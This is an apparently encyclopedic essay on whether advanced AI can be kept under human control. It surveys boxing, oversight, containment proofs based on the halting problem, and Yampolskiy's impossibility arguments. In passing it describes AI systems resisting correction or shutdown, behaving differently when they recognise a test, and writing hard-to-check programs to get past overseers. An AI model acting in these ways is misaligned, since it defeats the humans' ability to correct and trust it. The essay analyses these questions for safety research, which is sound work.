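# Whether advanced AI can be kept under human control, and what the answer means for safety research

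## What it means to control an AI system

People control an AI system if they can decide what it does, limit it, and correct or stop it. Nobody doubts that people can control a chess program, but researchers disagree about whether anyone could control an AI far more capable than its makers. Some argue that safety research should build the means of control if control is possible, and that such work is wasted if it isn't, or even misleading, because it reassures companies and governments that ought to be alarmed. Neither conclusion necessarily follows. Even if control is possible, working on it might be a poor use of the next researcher's time, and partial control might be well worth having even if perfect control is impossible.

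In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing thought it probable that machines would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should therefore at some stage "expect the machines to take control". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes this passage in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* and traces the danger to the usual way of building intelligent machines, in which engineers write down an objective and leave the machine to pursue it. People can seldom write down everything they care about, and a capable machine with a fixed and faulty objective has reason to gather resources and resist interference.

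Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that control is achievable, conceded in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the problem might be solvable, unsolvable, partly solvable or undecidable (meaning that no single algorithm can answer a yes-or-no question correctly in every case), and that nobody knew which with any confidence. Opinion has remained divided since. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of causal reasoning, counts 29 optimistic and 35 pessimistic chains on whether engineers can separate intelligence from motivation and build in alignment and control. Some of the optimists reason that AI lacks the drive to dominate because it never evolved. Others hold that a mind able to destroy the world would also be able to reason about ethics. Both arguments concern what an AI would want, and neither offers a way to stop one that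 wanted something else, which is the purpose of control.

### Superintelligence, alignment and containment

A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An overseer is a person, organisation or weaker AI that checks what a more capable AI does. For control, an AI's absolute capability matters less than the capability gap, which is how much more capable the AI is than its overseers, counting the tools and AI help they have. For example, a chess amateur can check a grandmaster's moves with a strong engine but not without one.

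*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses a related idea as a gap, $G(t) = C_{AI}(t) - C_{control}(t)$. Here $C_{AI}(t)$ is the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time $t$, and $C_{control}(t)$ is the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. Neither quantity has an established unit, so the formula can help people reason about control but can't measure it. The gap widens when capability grows faster than control, but control may still be adequate if it started with a margin to spare.

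Alignment means giving an AI aims that agree with what people want, so that it behaves well without being forced to. It differs from control roughly as hiring an honest cashier differs from counting the till every evening. Most shops do both, but the count works even if the cashier is dishonest, provided that the cashier cannot falsify it.

Containment, loosely, means keeping an AI's effects within bounds. Much of the dispute is about a far stricter notion, total containment, which guarantees that an AI is stopped whenever it would do harm and allowed to run otherwise. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) defines a machine as "containable" only if both conditions are met. A machine locked in a vault with the power off doesn't qualify, because it is also stopped when it would do no harm. The paper uses a theorem about what computers can decide to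 conclude that no general procedure could meet both conditions for a superintelligence.

### Limiting what an AI can do, or shaping what it wants

Bostrom sorted the proposed methods of control into two classes. The first, capability control, limits what an AI can do. Boxing, the plainest example, lets the AI affect the outside world only through a narrow, pre-approved channel, such as a text screen in a room with no network connection. Bostrom's other capability control methods are rewards that people hand out, deliberately inferior hardware or data, and tripwires that shut the system down when it crosses some boundary.

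Motivation selection shapes an AI's goals. In what Bostrom calls domesticity, designers severely limit the scope of those goals, so that the AI might aim only to answer the question it is given. Designers could also program ethical rules directly, give the AI a procedure for finding better moral rules than they know, or enhance a mind that is already benign.

Bostrom found weaknesses in both classes of method. A boxed AI has to communicate with somebody to be useful, and even a narrow channel leaves some risk. In an example that Alfonseca and colleagues repeat, a superintelligence that faithfully pursued the goal of maximising happiness might find it more efficient to destroy life on earth and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts. John Danaher, summarising the book for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, stresses that developers must have one class of method or the other in place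 before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the AI may hold a decisive advantage and nobody may be able to constrain it.

Whether capability control or motivation selection is harder depends on whether "hard" means hard to specify or hard to make work against a superintelligence. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure against a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), which uses requirements engineering (the discipline of stating exactly what a system must do), concludes that existing methods will most likely suffice for capability control, while motivation selection will be much harder to work out. The two judgements are compatible, because a box is easy to specify even though it may be impossible to keep a superintelligence in it. An AI that really had good motives would not try to escape, but specifying those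 motives is very difficult.

A temporary measure can still be worth having. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, observes that boxing, weakening and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, so that a careless developer's AI would overtake a careful developer's. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, because an AI under such limits might be nearly as useful as a friendly one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. A corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown and does not try to influence those decisions. Corrigibility falls on both sides of Bostrom's distinction between limiting an AI and shaping its motives, since it uses the AI's motives to protect people's power to limit it.

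### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control of an AI system from oversight, though laws and company policies often promise "human oversight" as if the two were the same. Control acts before or during an action, at the level of operations, and aims to prevent failure. Examples are programmed limits, sealed test environments, shutdown procedures and a person who must approve each step. Oversight takes place after the action or at the level of management and policy, and it works mostly by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving someone a reason to avoid the next one. Examples are incident reporting, audits, liability and the right to appeal an automated decision to a person. Testing a system for weaknesses before release is also oversight, because the test prevents nothing until somebody acts on its result. Manheim and Homewood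 therefore say that preventive oversight always depends on control.

Whether something counts as oversight or control depends partly on how the system is defined. An inspector at the end of an automated production line oversees the system if it consists only of the machines, but is one of its controls if it includes the whole factory. Manheim and Homewood accept this, and ask only that managers state which definition they are using and what the arrangement is for.

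Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight is useful because the two fail for different reasons. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge in time. An engine's fuel injection runs too fast for human judgement, so its designers set the limits, which they can do because they know the system and every condition it will meet. Nobody can list in advance every condition that a general-purpose AI will meet in an open-ended setting. Oversight depends on detecting the failure. A second reviewer can back up a careless one, but more review does not help when reviewers lack the understanding to recognise that kind of mistake. A person whose job is to click "approve" on decisions that a machine has already made provides neither control nor oversight in any useful sense. The dispute began with a broader sense of control, the ability to limit, correct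 or stop a system, and for that people need both control in the narrower sense and oversight.

Some writers set a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", which grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes it as requiring that people understand how the system decides, that they can intervene effectively, and that responsibility for the outcome leads back to a person. An operator who has a working off-switch but no idea what the machine is doing does not meet this standard. The standard is reasonable for a weapon or a surgical robot. But blame is a separate question from power, because people could trace responsibility for a disaster perfectly without having been able to prevent it.

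### What a controller needs

Much of the literature on losing control of AI never defines control. To fill this gap, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and strokes of luck, such as winning the lottery. The controller may be a person, a company, a government or a loose community, and may use anything from a heating system to a civil service to achieve its goals.

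Such a controller needs four things. It must be able to set goals, and to drop or replace them when they prove unattainable or stop serving their purpose. It must have a working control loop, which senses the situation, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses the result. A thermostat does this with a thermometer and a boiler, and a government does it with statistics and laws. The controller must also have enough capacity to deal with the conditions it faces. A boiler that is too weak for a blizzard will not keep the room warm, however accurate the thermometer. Finally, the controller must use its capacity, which is why Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice.

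The last requirement is alignment among the parts. A delivery company relies on drivers who have their own goals, and it uses routes, rules and bonuses to align those goals with its own where it matters. The drivers' unrelated goals are not the company's concern. The example applies fairly well to AI, since it shows that a controller can direct an agent without dictating each movement. Drivers with more discretion cope better with a closed road, but they also have more ways to do something the company would not like. This trade-off is sharper with AI agents, because an agent with few permitted actions is easy to control but not very useful.

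Chin and colleagues conclude that "absolute control" does not exist. No goal is certain to be achieved, no control loop is free of faults, no system has a response to every possible disturbance, and a controller who delegates gives up some power. These limits apply to the delivery company as much as to an AI laboratory, so the impossibility of absolute control is no special reason to despair about AI.

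### The law of requisite variety

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby made the demand for capacity precise in his law of requisite variety, published in 1956. "Variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose that a system can face 12 distinct disturbances, that its controller has 4 distinct responses, and that the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes. The controller must use at least one response for 3 or more disturbances, so however it assigns its responses, at least 3 different outcomes are possible. To hold the system to a single outcome, the controller would need 12 responses.

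Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula:

$$V(E) \geq V(D) - V(R) - K$$

$V(E)$ is the variety of outcomes, $V(D)$ that of disturbances and $V(R)$ that of responses. All are measured on a logarithmic scale, so dividing 12 by 4 becomes a subtraction. In bits, 3.58 minus 2 is 1.58, the base-2 logarithm of 3. $K$ is buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances without a decision from the controller, as thick walls do for a heated room. If buffering made the 12 disturbances equivalent in pairs, only 6 would need distinct responses, and 4 responses could limit the outcomes to 2.

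People often quote the law without $K$, as the rule that a controller must have at least as much variety as what it controls. Principia Cybernetica Web points out that this stronger version does not always hold. For example, a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements still finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

When Ashby's law is applied to AI, the disturbances are the different things an AI might do, and the responses are what its overseers can do about them. A more capable AI can do more things, which seems to put overseers at a disadvantage. But overseers can change every term on the right-hand side. Boxing reduces the number of disturbances, better tools and AI assistants add responses, and backups or spare capacity serve as buffers. The law also concerns only the number of outcomes, not their quality, and 3 outcomes may all be acceptable.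 The law's premise doesn't hold for an off-switch that works, because using it always leaves the machine off, whatever the machine had been doing. However, a machine that is off does no work. Ashby's law is most restrictive for people who want a powerful AI to run freely and also want a narrow range of results.

### Losing control well below superintelligence

Since Chin and colleagues tie control to people's own goals, people can lose it without any AI gaining it or wanting anything. Their examples include courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. Both illustrate Ashby's law, because AI multiplies the disturbances while the institution's capacity to respond stays the same. They also cite an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against the airline's policy, AI agents that inadvertently brought down cloud services while working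 on the code, and people whose skills decay after long reliance on AI help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that limited systems can create difficult control problems when people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

Under such a broad definition, almost any institutional failure that involves a computer counts as a loss of control, even though the airline could have switched its chatbot off that afternoon. Most people fear something narrower and worse, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter to them. None of these examples reaches that state, but they matter to the dispute because control of stronger systems would depend on oversight by courts, firms and expert reviewers. If weak AI reduces these overseers' ability to notice and respond to problems, the capability gap widens because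 people have become less capable.

### Three strengths of claim

"Control is possible" can mean at least three things, and opponents in this debate often refute one while their rivals are defending another.

It can mean a guarantee against all harm. This is total containment, and a single counterexample defeats it.

Control can mean a low and known rate of failure. Engineers apply this standard to aircraft and power stations, and it is close to what Chin and colleagues mean by "reliably". A low rate does not guarantee that failures won't happen. If an AI takes a million independent actions a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of serious failure, the chance of getting through a day without one is about 37 per cent. Knowing the rate is harder than keeping it low. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials in a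 row without a failure, and the trials must resemble real use. The calculation would be worthless if the AI behaved differently when it recognised a test.

Control can also mean the ability to notice a failure and recover from it. Banks handle fraud this way. They stop some of it as it happens, discover more of it later, and reverse the transactions. According to Manheim and Homewood, recovery requires that someone detect the failure soon enough and that people be able to undo or at least soften the harm. They add that oversight which only reviews failures afterwards is not enough to prevent loss of control of AI systems.

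The three claims need different evidence. A proof that no procedure can rule out every harm refutes the claim of a guarantee but not the other two. A long record of incidents that people caught and repaired supports the claim about recovery, but only for failures like those in the record. It provides little evidence that people could recover from a failure in which the AI takes away the means of repair.

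## The argument that control is impossible in principle

Some researchers argue that controlling a superintelligence is mathematically impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no general method can answer certain yes-or-no questions about computer programs. An AI is a computer program, and whether it will do harm appears to be one of those questions. If the argument is correct, no amount of engineering, money or time can overcome this limit. The argument is directly about total containment, but some of its supporters draw much wider conclusions.

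### The halting problem

Some programs halt, such as one that adds two numbers and prints the sum. Others run for ever, such as one that counts upwards from one and stops only when it reaches a negative number. To solve the halting problem, someone would have to write a single program that could take any program and any input and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether that program would halt on that input.

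Suppose someone had such a program, D. Programs are text, so D could be part of another program, G, that takes a program's text as input. G runs D to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. G loops forever if D predicts that the program would halt, and halts if D predicts that it would not. When G is given its own text, it therefore loops if D predicts that G will halt and halts if D predicts that G will loop. D is wrong in either case, so D cannot exist.

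*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares D to a library catalogue that lists whether each book's author will write a sequel. The catalogue is wrong as soon as one author looks up their entry and does the opposite.

The proof does not rule out predicting what many particular programs will do, as the adding and counting programs show. If a program halts, waiting long enough will reveal it, but no amount of waiting can show that a program will run for ever. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, points out that the same is true of forbidden actions. Watching a program for long enough will reveal any violation, but a thousand harmless steps do not prove that the next one will be harmless.

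### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two hypothetical functions. Harm(R, D) determines whether program R would harm people if it ran on input D. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the program if Harm returns yes and lets it run if Harm returns no. Control is only as reliable as Harm, so the proof focuses on Harm.

The proof uses one specially built program, HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine T, which is the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and an input I for that machine. HaltHarm then does two things in order:

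1. It runs T on I in isolation, so that nothing T does can hurt anyone.
2. If T finishes, it runs a procedure called HarmHumans, which harms people and takes a finite time.

HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever. Suppose that Harm always gave the right answer. Running Harm on HaltHarm with a given T and I would then show whether T halts on I, because Harm would answer yes if T halts and no if it doesn't. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so neither Harm nor Control can exist.

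This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't depend on anything special about harm or intelligence. If the second step printed the letter X instead of harming people, the same argument would prove that no program can tell, for every other program, whether that program will ever print an X.

H. G. Rice had proved the general result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable, where a non-trivial property is one that some programs have and others lack. For example, no algorithm can check, for every program, whether it only ever outputs even numbers. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's description, so anyone can still check whether a Turing machine has at most 100 states.

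Alfonseca and colleagues infer from Rice's theorem that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is a non-trivial property too. This is reading too much into the theorem. "Plays legal chess" is also a non-trivial property, so no algorithm can decide whether every program has it, yet people have no trouble recognising a chess program.

### What a superintelligence would run

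A theorem about programs in general applies to a superintelligence only under further assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given to it as data. They also assume that the state of the world, which is the AI's input, could include any such program, and that the AI can take at least one harmful action.

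This assumption answers the objection that people would need to check only the one superintelligence they had built. If a single program can run every other program, predicting what it will do on every input is as hard as predicting what all of them will do, and no algorithm can do that.

The argument assumes that an AI will run any program it can run, which is doubtful. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, objected to this step soon after the paper came out. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), CSER pointed out that a person with pencil and paper is also a universal machine, as Turing remarked, but that people do not carry out arbitrary computations for no reason. Engineers could in principle build an AI that did not run arbitrary subroutines, even if it surpassed people at everything they routinely do.

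An AI might even run arbitrary programs safely, as long as their results could not trigger anything dangerous. A web browser, for example, runs whatever scripts websites send it. Its makers cannot predict whether every script will halt, but they do not need to, because the browser keeps scripts away from the user's files. Browsers do have security flaws, but these come from mistakes in design and code that engineers can fix.

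The argument from computability still has new supporters. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper, uses Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. (Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute.) That may well be true of some of the AI's behaviour, but it is possible to predict what matters about a program without predicting everything it does. For example, nobody knows which digit of pi a program will print after running for a trillion years, but it will be a digit from 0 to 9.

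### Checking some programs instead of all

CSER compares the situation with mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, programmers routinely work out what particular programs will do, and specialists have formally verified whole operating systems, which means they proved mathematically that the systems meet their specifications.

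However, a particular program can still be very hard to check. Pérez-Acle describes a short, readable program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program keeps the safe closed forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so no one can certify that the program is safe. A test run examined every even number up to about two million without opening the safe, but that does not settle whether the program would ever open it.

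Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point with busy beavers, which are small Turing machines that write as many symbols as possible before halting. When they wrote, the best five-state machine found so far ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others remained unresolved. They reasoned that a superintelligence must be harder to inspect than these machines. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The problem had taken decades to solve, which supports their point about difficulty, but the proof also shows that people can solve particular cases of a problem that is undecidable in general.

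Total containment requires a checker that stops every harmful program and never stops a harmless one. The theorem shows that no checker can do both for all programs. But a checker can stop every harmful program if it refuses any program it cannot verify as harmless, which means it will also stop some harmless ones.

Pérez-Acle makes this precise. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no program it must refuse. It doesn't matter which other harmless programs are on the list. The eBPF verifier, which guards the core of the Linux operating system, works this way, admitting only extension programs that it can prove safe.

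Such caution can exclude many safe machines. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a simple kind with three, four and five states, and applied the crudest safe rule, which admits a machine only if it contains no forbidden operation. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. A better rule would admit more of the safe machines, since exact checking is possible for machines this small.

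Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people can approximate a solution. In the best case, they write, this leaves "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate when deciding if a machine is harmful". This error rate does not distinguish between approving a harmful machine and rejecting a harmless one. Nothing in the proof prevents a cautious checker from making only the second kind of error, if someone can define harm precisely.

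However, they deny that restricting the class of programs could help with a superintelligence. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence would have powerful sensors, take the whole state of the world as its input, and use a Turing-complete programming language, one that can express any computation. They think this is unavoidable if people want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

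The point about programming languages is weak, because a program in a Turing-complete language can still be easy to check. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. The proof also does not show that ending an epidemic requires an AI to run arbitrary computations. The point about the world is better. A railway engineer can define a collision exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of harm to people, and a checker would also need to predict how an AI's actions would affect them. These difficulties are serious, but they have little to do with the halting problem and would remain even if it had a solution.

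### Time limits and rare cases

Another way around undecidability is to limit how long a program may run. It is decidable whether a program will open the safe within an hour, because one can run it for an hour in a sealed environment and see. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this test. The proof reuses the argument about the author who reads the catalogue. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any prediction that arrives well before the time limit is wrong.

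This is a problem for anyone who hopes to read an AI's plans and approve them instantly with perfect accuracy. It is less of a problem if programs run in a sandbox, where a monitor can block a forbidden operation when the program attempts it. The monitor does not need to predict what the program will do, but it does need to recognise the forbidden operation, and a sandbox does not help with harm that only appears later in the outside world.

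To see how often the problem arises, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, each 4 to 24 instructions long. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but missed 30.2 per cent of those with 24. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

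That result is only partly reassuring. Random short programs are a poor model of what an AI would write, and Pérez-Acle does not offer them as one. An AI trying to get something past its overseers would also have reason to write programs that are hard to check, so undecidability matters most if the AI is already working against them. A cautious checker could still refuse programs that are hard to check, but the AI would get less done.

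### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI, and propose building only AIs that people can check. Designers would start with components proven to have a desirable property and join them only in ways that preserve it. They could build an unlimited number of different systems this way.

Halting is the property that matters most to Melo and colleagues. A feed-forward neural network always halts because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If the input is $L$ bits long, there are $2^L$ possible inputs, and in principle someone could run the network on each one and apply a "judge function", which classifies the output as acceptable or not. Whether the network always satisfies the judge is therefore decidable, but nobody could check it this way in practice. A 300-bit input, which is less than 40 characters of ordinary text, has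 more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

They therefore suggest a filter. The judge examines each output as the network produces it, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless one. Every output that leaves the system then satisfies the judge, and nobody has to predict what the network will produce.

The guarantee breaks down when developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues would restore it with a counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps, or with an objective that makes it less and less attractive to continue:

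$$U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t)$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$, and $C(t)$ is a cost that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. They compare the result to biological mortality. A counter that the AI cannot alter is more reliable than the objective, because it stops the AI whatever the AI is pursuing. The cost stops the AI only if it really pursues $U$, and whether an AI pursues the objective its designers gave it is what they were trying to establish.

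In their reply, Melo and colleagues refute the claim that undecidability makes a provably aligned AI impossible, but they don't show how to build a useful one. Most importantly, they assume that someone already has a judge function, and they acknowledge that defining one is the main practical difficulty. A judge that evaluates one output at a time might also approve every step of a plan that is harmful as a whole. Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that halting does not guarantee alignment, since a machine can do harm and then halt, and that designers could use the same method to build a provably misaligned machine. Finally, they do not show that a system built this way could be as capable as a superintelligence.

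Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the problem takes another form if AI is restricted to finite machines. One fixed finite system can be checked in principle, though the check may need more computation than anyone could ever perform. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can determine, for every safety property, whether it holds across all possible finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this matters because an advanced AI would rewrite itself, and a safety certificate for one version would not cover later ones. Another application of Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether the next rewrite will keep it safe. An AI could be certified permanently only if it had stopped changing in ways that affected its behaviour.

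But this again assumes that the AI may change in any way. Engineers could instead require each new version to come with a proof of safety, and keep the old version running until a checker had accepted the proof. This would rule out some harmless changes that are hard to prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes measures like this as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, and grants that the theorems do not show that self-modifying systems are actually unsafe. None of these theorems provides an estimate of how much capability people would have to give up to get an AI they could check, which remains in dispute.

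### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs, and makes a broader case that does not rest on it. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" The car's response depends on what kind of control the passenger has:

| Kind of control | What the car does |
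|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order, and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from exercise |

Yampolskiy argues that none of these guarantees both safety and control. He challenges explicit control with a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false". Someone orders the AI, "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order said. He concludes that the AI is not under control in either case.

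The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every order a person can put into words. But the person loses no control as a result, because the order did not ask for anything in particular. A sergeant who shouted "Disobey!" at a soldier would confuse him but would not lose command of the platoon. Likewise, the passenger can still tell the car to stop, and it will. A much stronger objection to literal obedience is that the car might stop dead on a motorway when told to.

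Yampolskiy is more persuasive about delegated control. He argues that a superintelligent adviser would be useful only if its judgement differed from people's own, so people who always followed it would no longer be in charge, however well it treated them. He compares them to babies, whose parents look after them but do not take orders from them. Complete delegation does mean losing control, at least if people cannot take back what they have delegated.

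He gives far less attention to implicit and aligned control, which he treats as compromises that lie between the extremes and guarantee neither safety nor control. Commenting on von Wendt and Ellen's summary of the paper, a reader on LessWrong complained that the claim that no such compromise could work was unsupported. The complaint is justified. A good taxi driver pulls over where it is safe, asks if the instructions are unclear, and stops when the passenger insists. The driver can't guarantee perfect safety or perfect obedience, but most passengers get enough of both.

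Another of Yampolskiy's dilemmas concerns malicious people. If an AI obeys everyone, some people will order it to do terrible things, and if it refuses them, they do not control it. This dilemma is about which people should have control and what they may do with it. Societies face the same question with armies and power stations, and they answer it, with varying success, by giving authority to only some people. The dilemma looks like a failure of control under Yampolskiy's definition of the control problem because he asks how humanity can remain "safely in control".

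### Prediction, explanation and verification

Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from many fields, including economics, voting theory and physics. Three of the limits he describes are most relevant to control: people cannot fully predict a superintelligence, fully understand its explanations, or fully verify its safety.

Yampolskiy's proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable starts by supposing that a person could accurately predict its decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But anyone with a copy of the program could predict its decisions by running the copy, however intelligent they were. Even if the conclusion is right, it applies to the AI's exact actions, and Yampolskiy allows that people might still make useful statistical predictions. An overseer may also care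 about only one prediction, such as whether the AI can get out of a sealed system.

Yampolskiy argues that some of an AI's decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it cannot fully represent a mind with many more. This is plausible, but control rarely requires full understanding. No engineer can keep track of every transistor in a modern processor, yet engineers understand processors well enough to design them, test them and switch them off. It is harder to say whether a simplified explanation of an AI would leave out something dangerous, and the answer depends on the explanation.

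He draws a related conclusion from the "good regulator" theorem of Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, the originator of the law of requisite variety. In his reading, every effective controller must contain a model of what it controls, and people cannot model a superintelligence. But the theorem, as he quotes it, covers only regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible. A prison wall, for example, regulates where prisoners go without containing a model of their minds.

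Verification can never provide complete certainty, because the checker might have a bug or the hardware might fail. Yampolskiy says that even mathematical proofs and ordinary software permit only probabilistic confidence. Yet he also calls a program that plays noughts and crosses "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". A checker for that program might also have a bug, so his description implies that control does not require complete certainty. A superintelligence would be vastly harder to verify, but the impossibility of certainty does not settle how much confidence people can reach.

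Yampolskiy accepts that in theory designers could avoid Rice's theorem by building a particular AI with safety in mind, but he doubts that they will. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference attracts about 10,000 people, and a safety workshop there about 100. He calculates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as others, they would have at most a 9 per cent chance of building the first artificial general intelligence, leaving a 91 per cent chance of having to deal with an "arbitrary" AI.

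Workshop attendance is weak evidence of who will build what, and the calculation also relies on two senses of "arbitrary". In Rice's theorem, an arbitrary program is any program, including one written to defeat the checker. An AI from a careless company is arbitrary only in the sense that nobody designed it for safety. The company still chooses its structure and training data, and can limit how long it runs. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a neural network, and nobody knows what most of them do, which is a real worry. But a single pass through such a network always ends, so the obstacle to checking it is the amount of work, not undecidability.

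### Five constraints on complete control

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* organises much of this material into five constraints. Haider defines complete control as the ability to fully predict an AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. Two of the constraints repeat arguments already described. Incompleteness is the paradox of the order to disobey, and incomputability is the proof from the halting problem.

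Indeterminacy means that people cannot reduce morality to a set of rules. A self-driving car might have to choose between hitting pedestrians and swerving into a barrier, which could hurt its passengers, and moral theories differ on which it should do. Facts alone cannot settle the question because, as David Hume argued, statements about what is do not imply what ought to be. This is a serious obstacle to programming an AI with the correct values. Indeterminacy matters less for control, since people can stop a machine without agreeing on a complete theory of ethics.

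Incorrigibility is an AI's tendency to resist correction or shutdown that would interfere with its goal. Haider cites work showing that proposed methods of preventing this have gaps. These gaps are good reason for concern, but they don't prove that every possible method must have them.

Haider's argument for unverifiability rests on Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove, in general, that everything it proves is true. Haider illustrates the difficulty with an AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. To build a more powerful successor that also acts only on proofs, Deep Thought 1.0 would have to prove that the successor's proofs are trustworthy. It cannot do this if the successor uses the same system of logic or a stronger one.

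This adds to the problem of self-modification because it affects even an AI that sincerely wants to keep its successors safe. Requiring a proof for every new version does not fully solve this, since the versions may differ in what they accept as a proof. An outside overseer has more options. Logicians can use a stronger system to prove that another system is trustworthy, although they must then take the stronger one on trust. Mathematicians have worked this way for about a century without much trouble.

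Despite the paper's title, Haider supports continued work on control. Haider recommends that people stop pursuing perfect containment and put their resources into detecting dangerous behaviour, monitoring AI systems as they run, and keeping people involved in decisions. Haider also still considers formal verification useful as an approximation.

### From "not fully" to "not at all"

Yampolskiy draws a much stronger conclusion from similar premises. His paper begins with the claim that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled" and concludes that people cannot permanently control a superintelligence and that no safe design exists. He also thinks that researchers should show the control problem to be solvable before they spend resources on it. In the closing pages, he urges more funding for safety research because "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts". The opening claim is consistent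 with this final advice, just as drivers on an icy road have fewer accidents if they slow down, even though they cannot fully control the car. But neither the claim nor the advice implies that control is impossible.

An argument that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled needs a further premise to show that it cannot be controlled at all. Yampolskiy offers one when he writes that, for risks to humanity's existence, "there is no such thing as partial safety". If this means that people should never accept such a risk, it may be a good reason not to build a superintelligence. As a claim about safety measures, though, it is false. A measure that reduced the chance of human extinction from 20 per cent to 2 per cent would be extremely valuable, even though it would not provide complete safety.

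A better argument is that risk accumulates over time. Yampolskiy holds that every security system eventually fails, and a failure with a superintelligence might be permanent. If the chance of disaster were 1 per cent every year, people would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 years. Partial control would then only delay disaster. But this conclusion depends on the annual risk staying constant. If it were 1 per cent in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk over all future time would be less than 2 per cent. No theorem establishes which pattern is more realistic. The risk might fall as people learned from experience, or rise as AI systems became more capable.

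Alfonseca and colleagues distinguish proof of safety from practical confidence more carefully than many who cite them. They point out that people use their phones every day even though nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence, but add that computability theory cannot answer the question. Yampolskiy bases his answer on the difference in intelligence, saying there seems to be no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. The halting problem cannot support that claim, because Turing's proof applies equally to programs far less capable than people.

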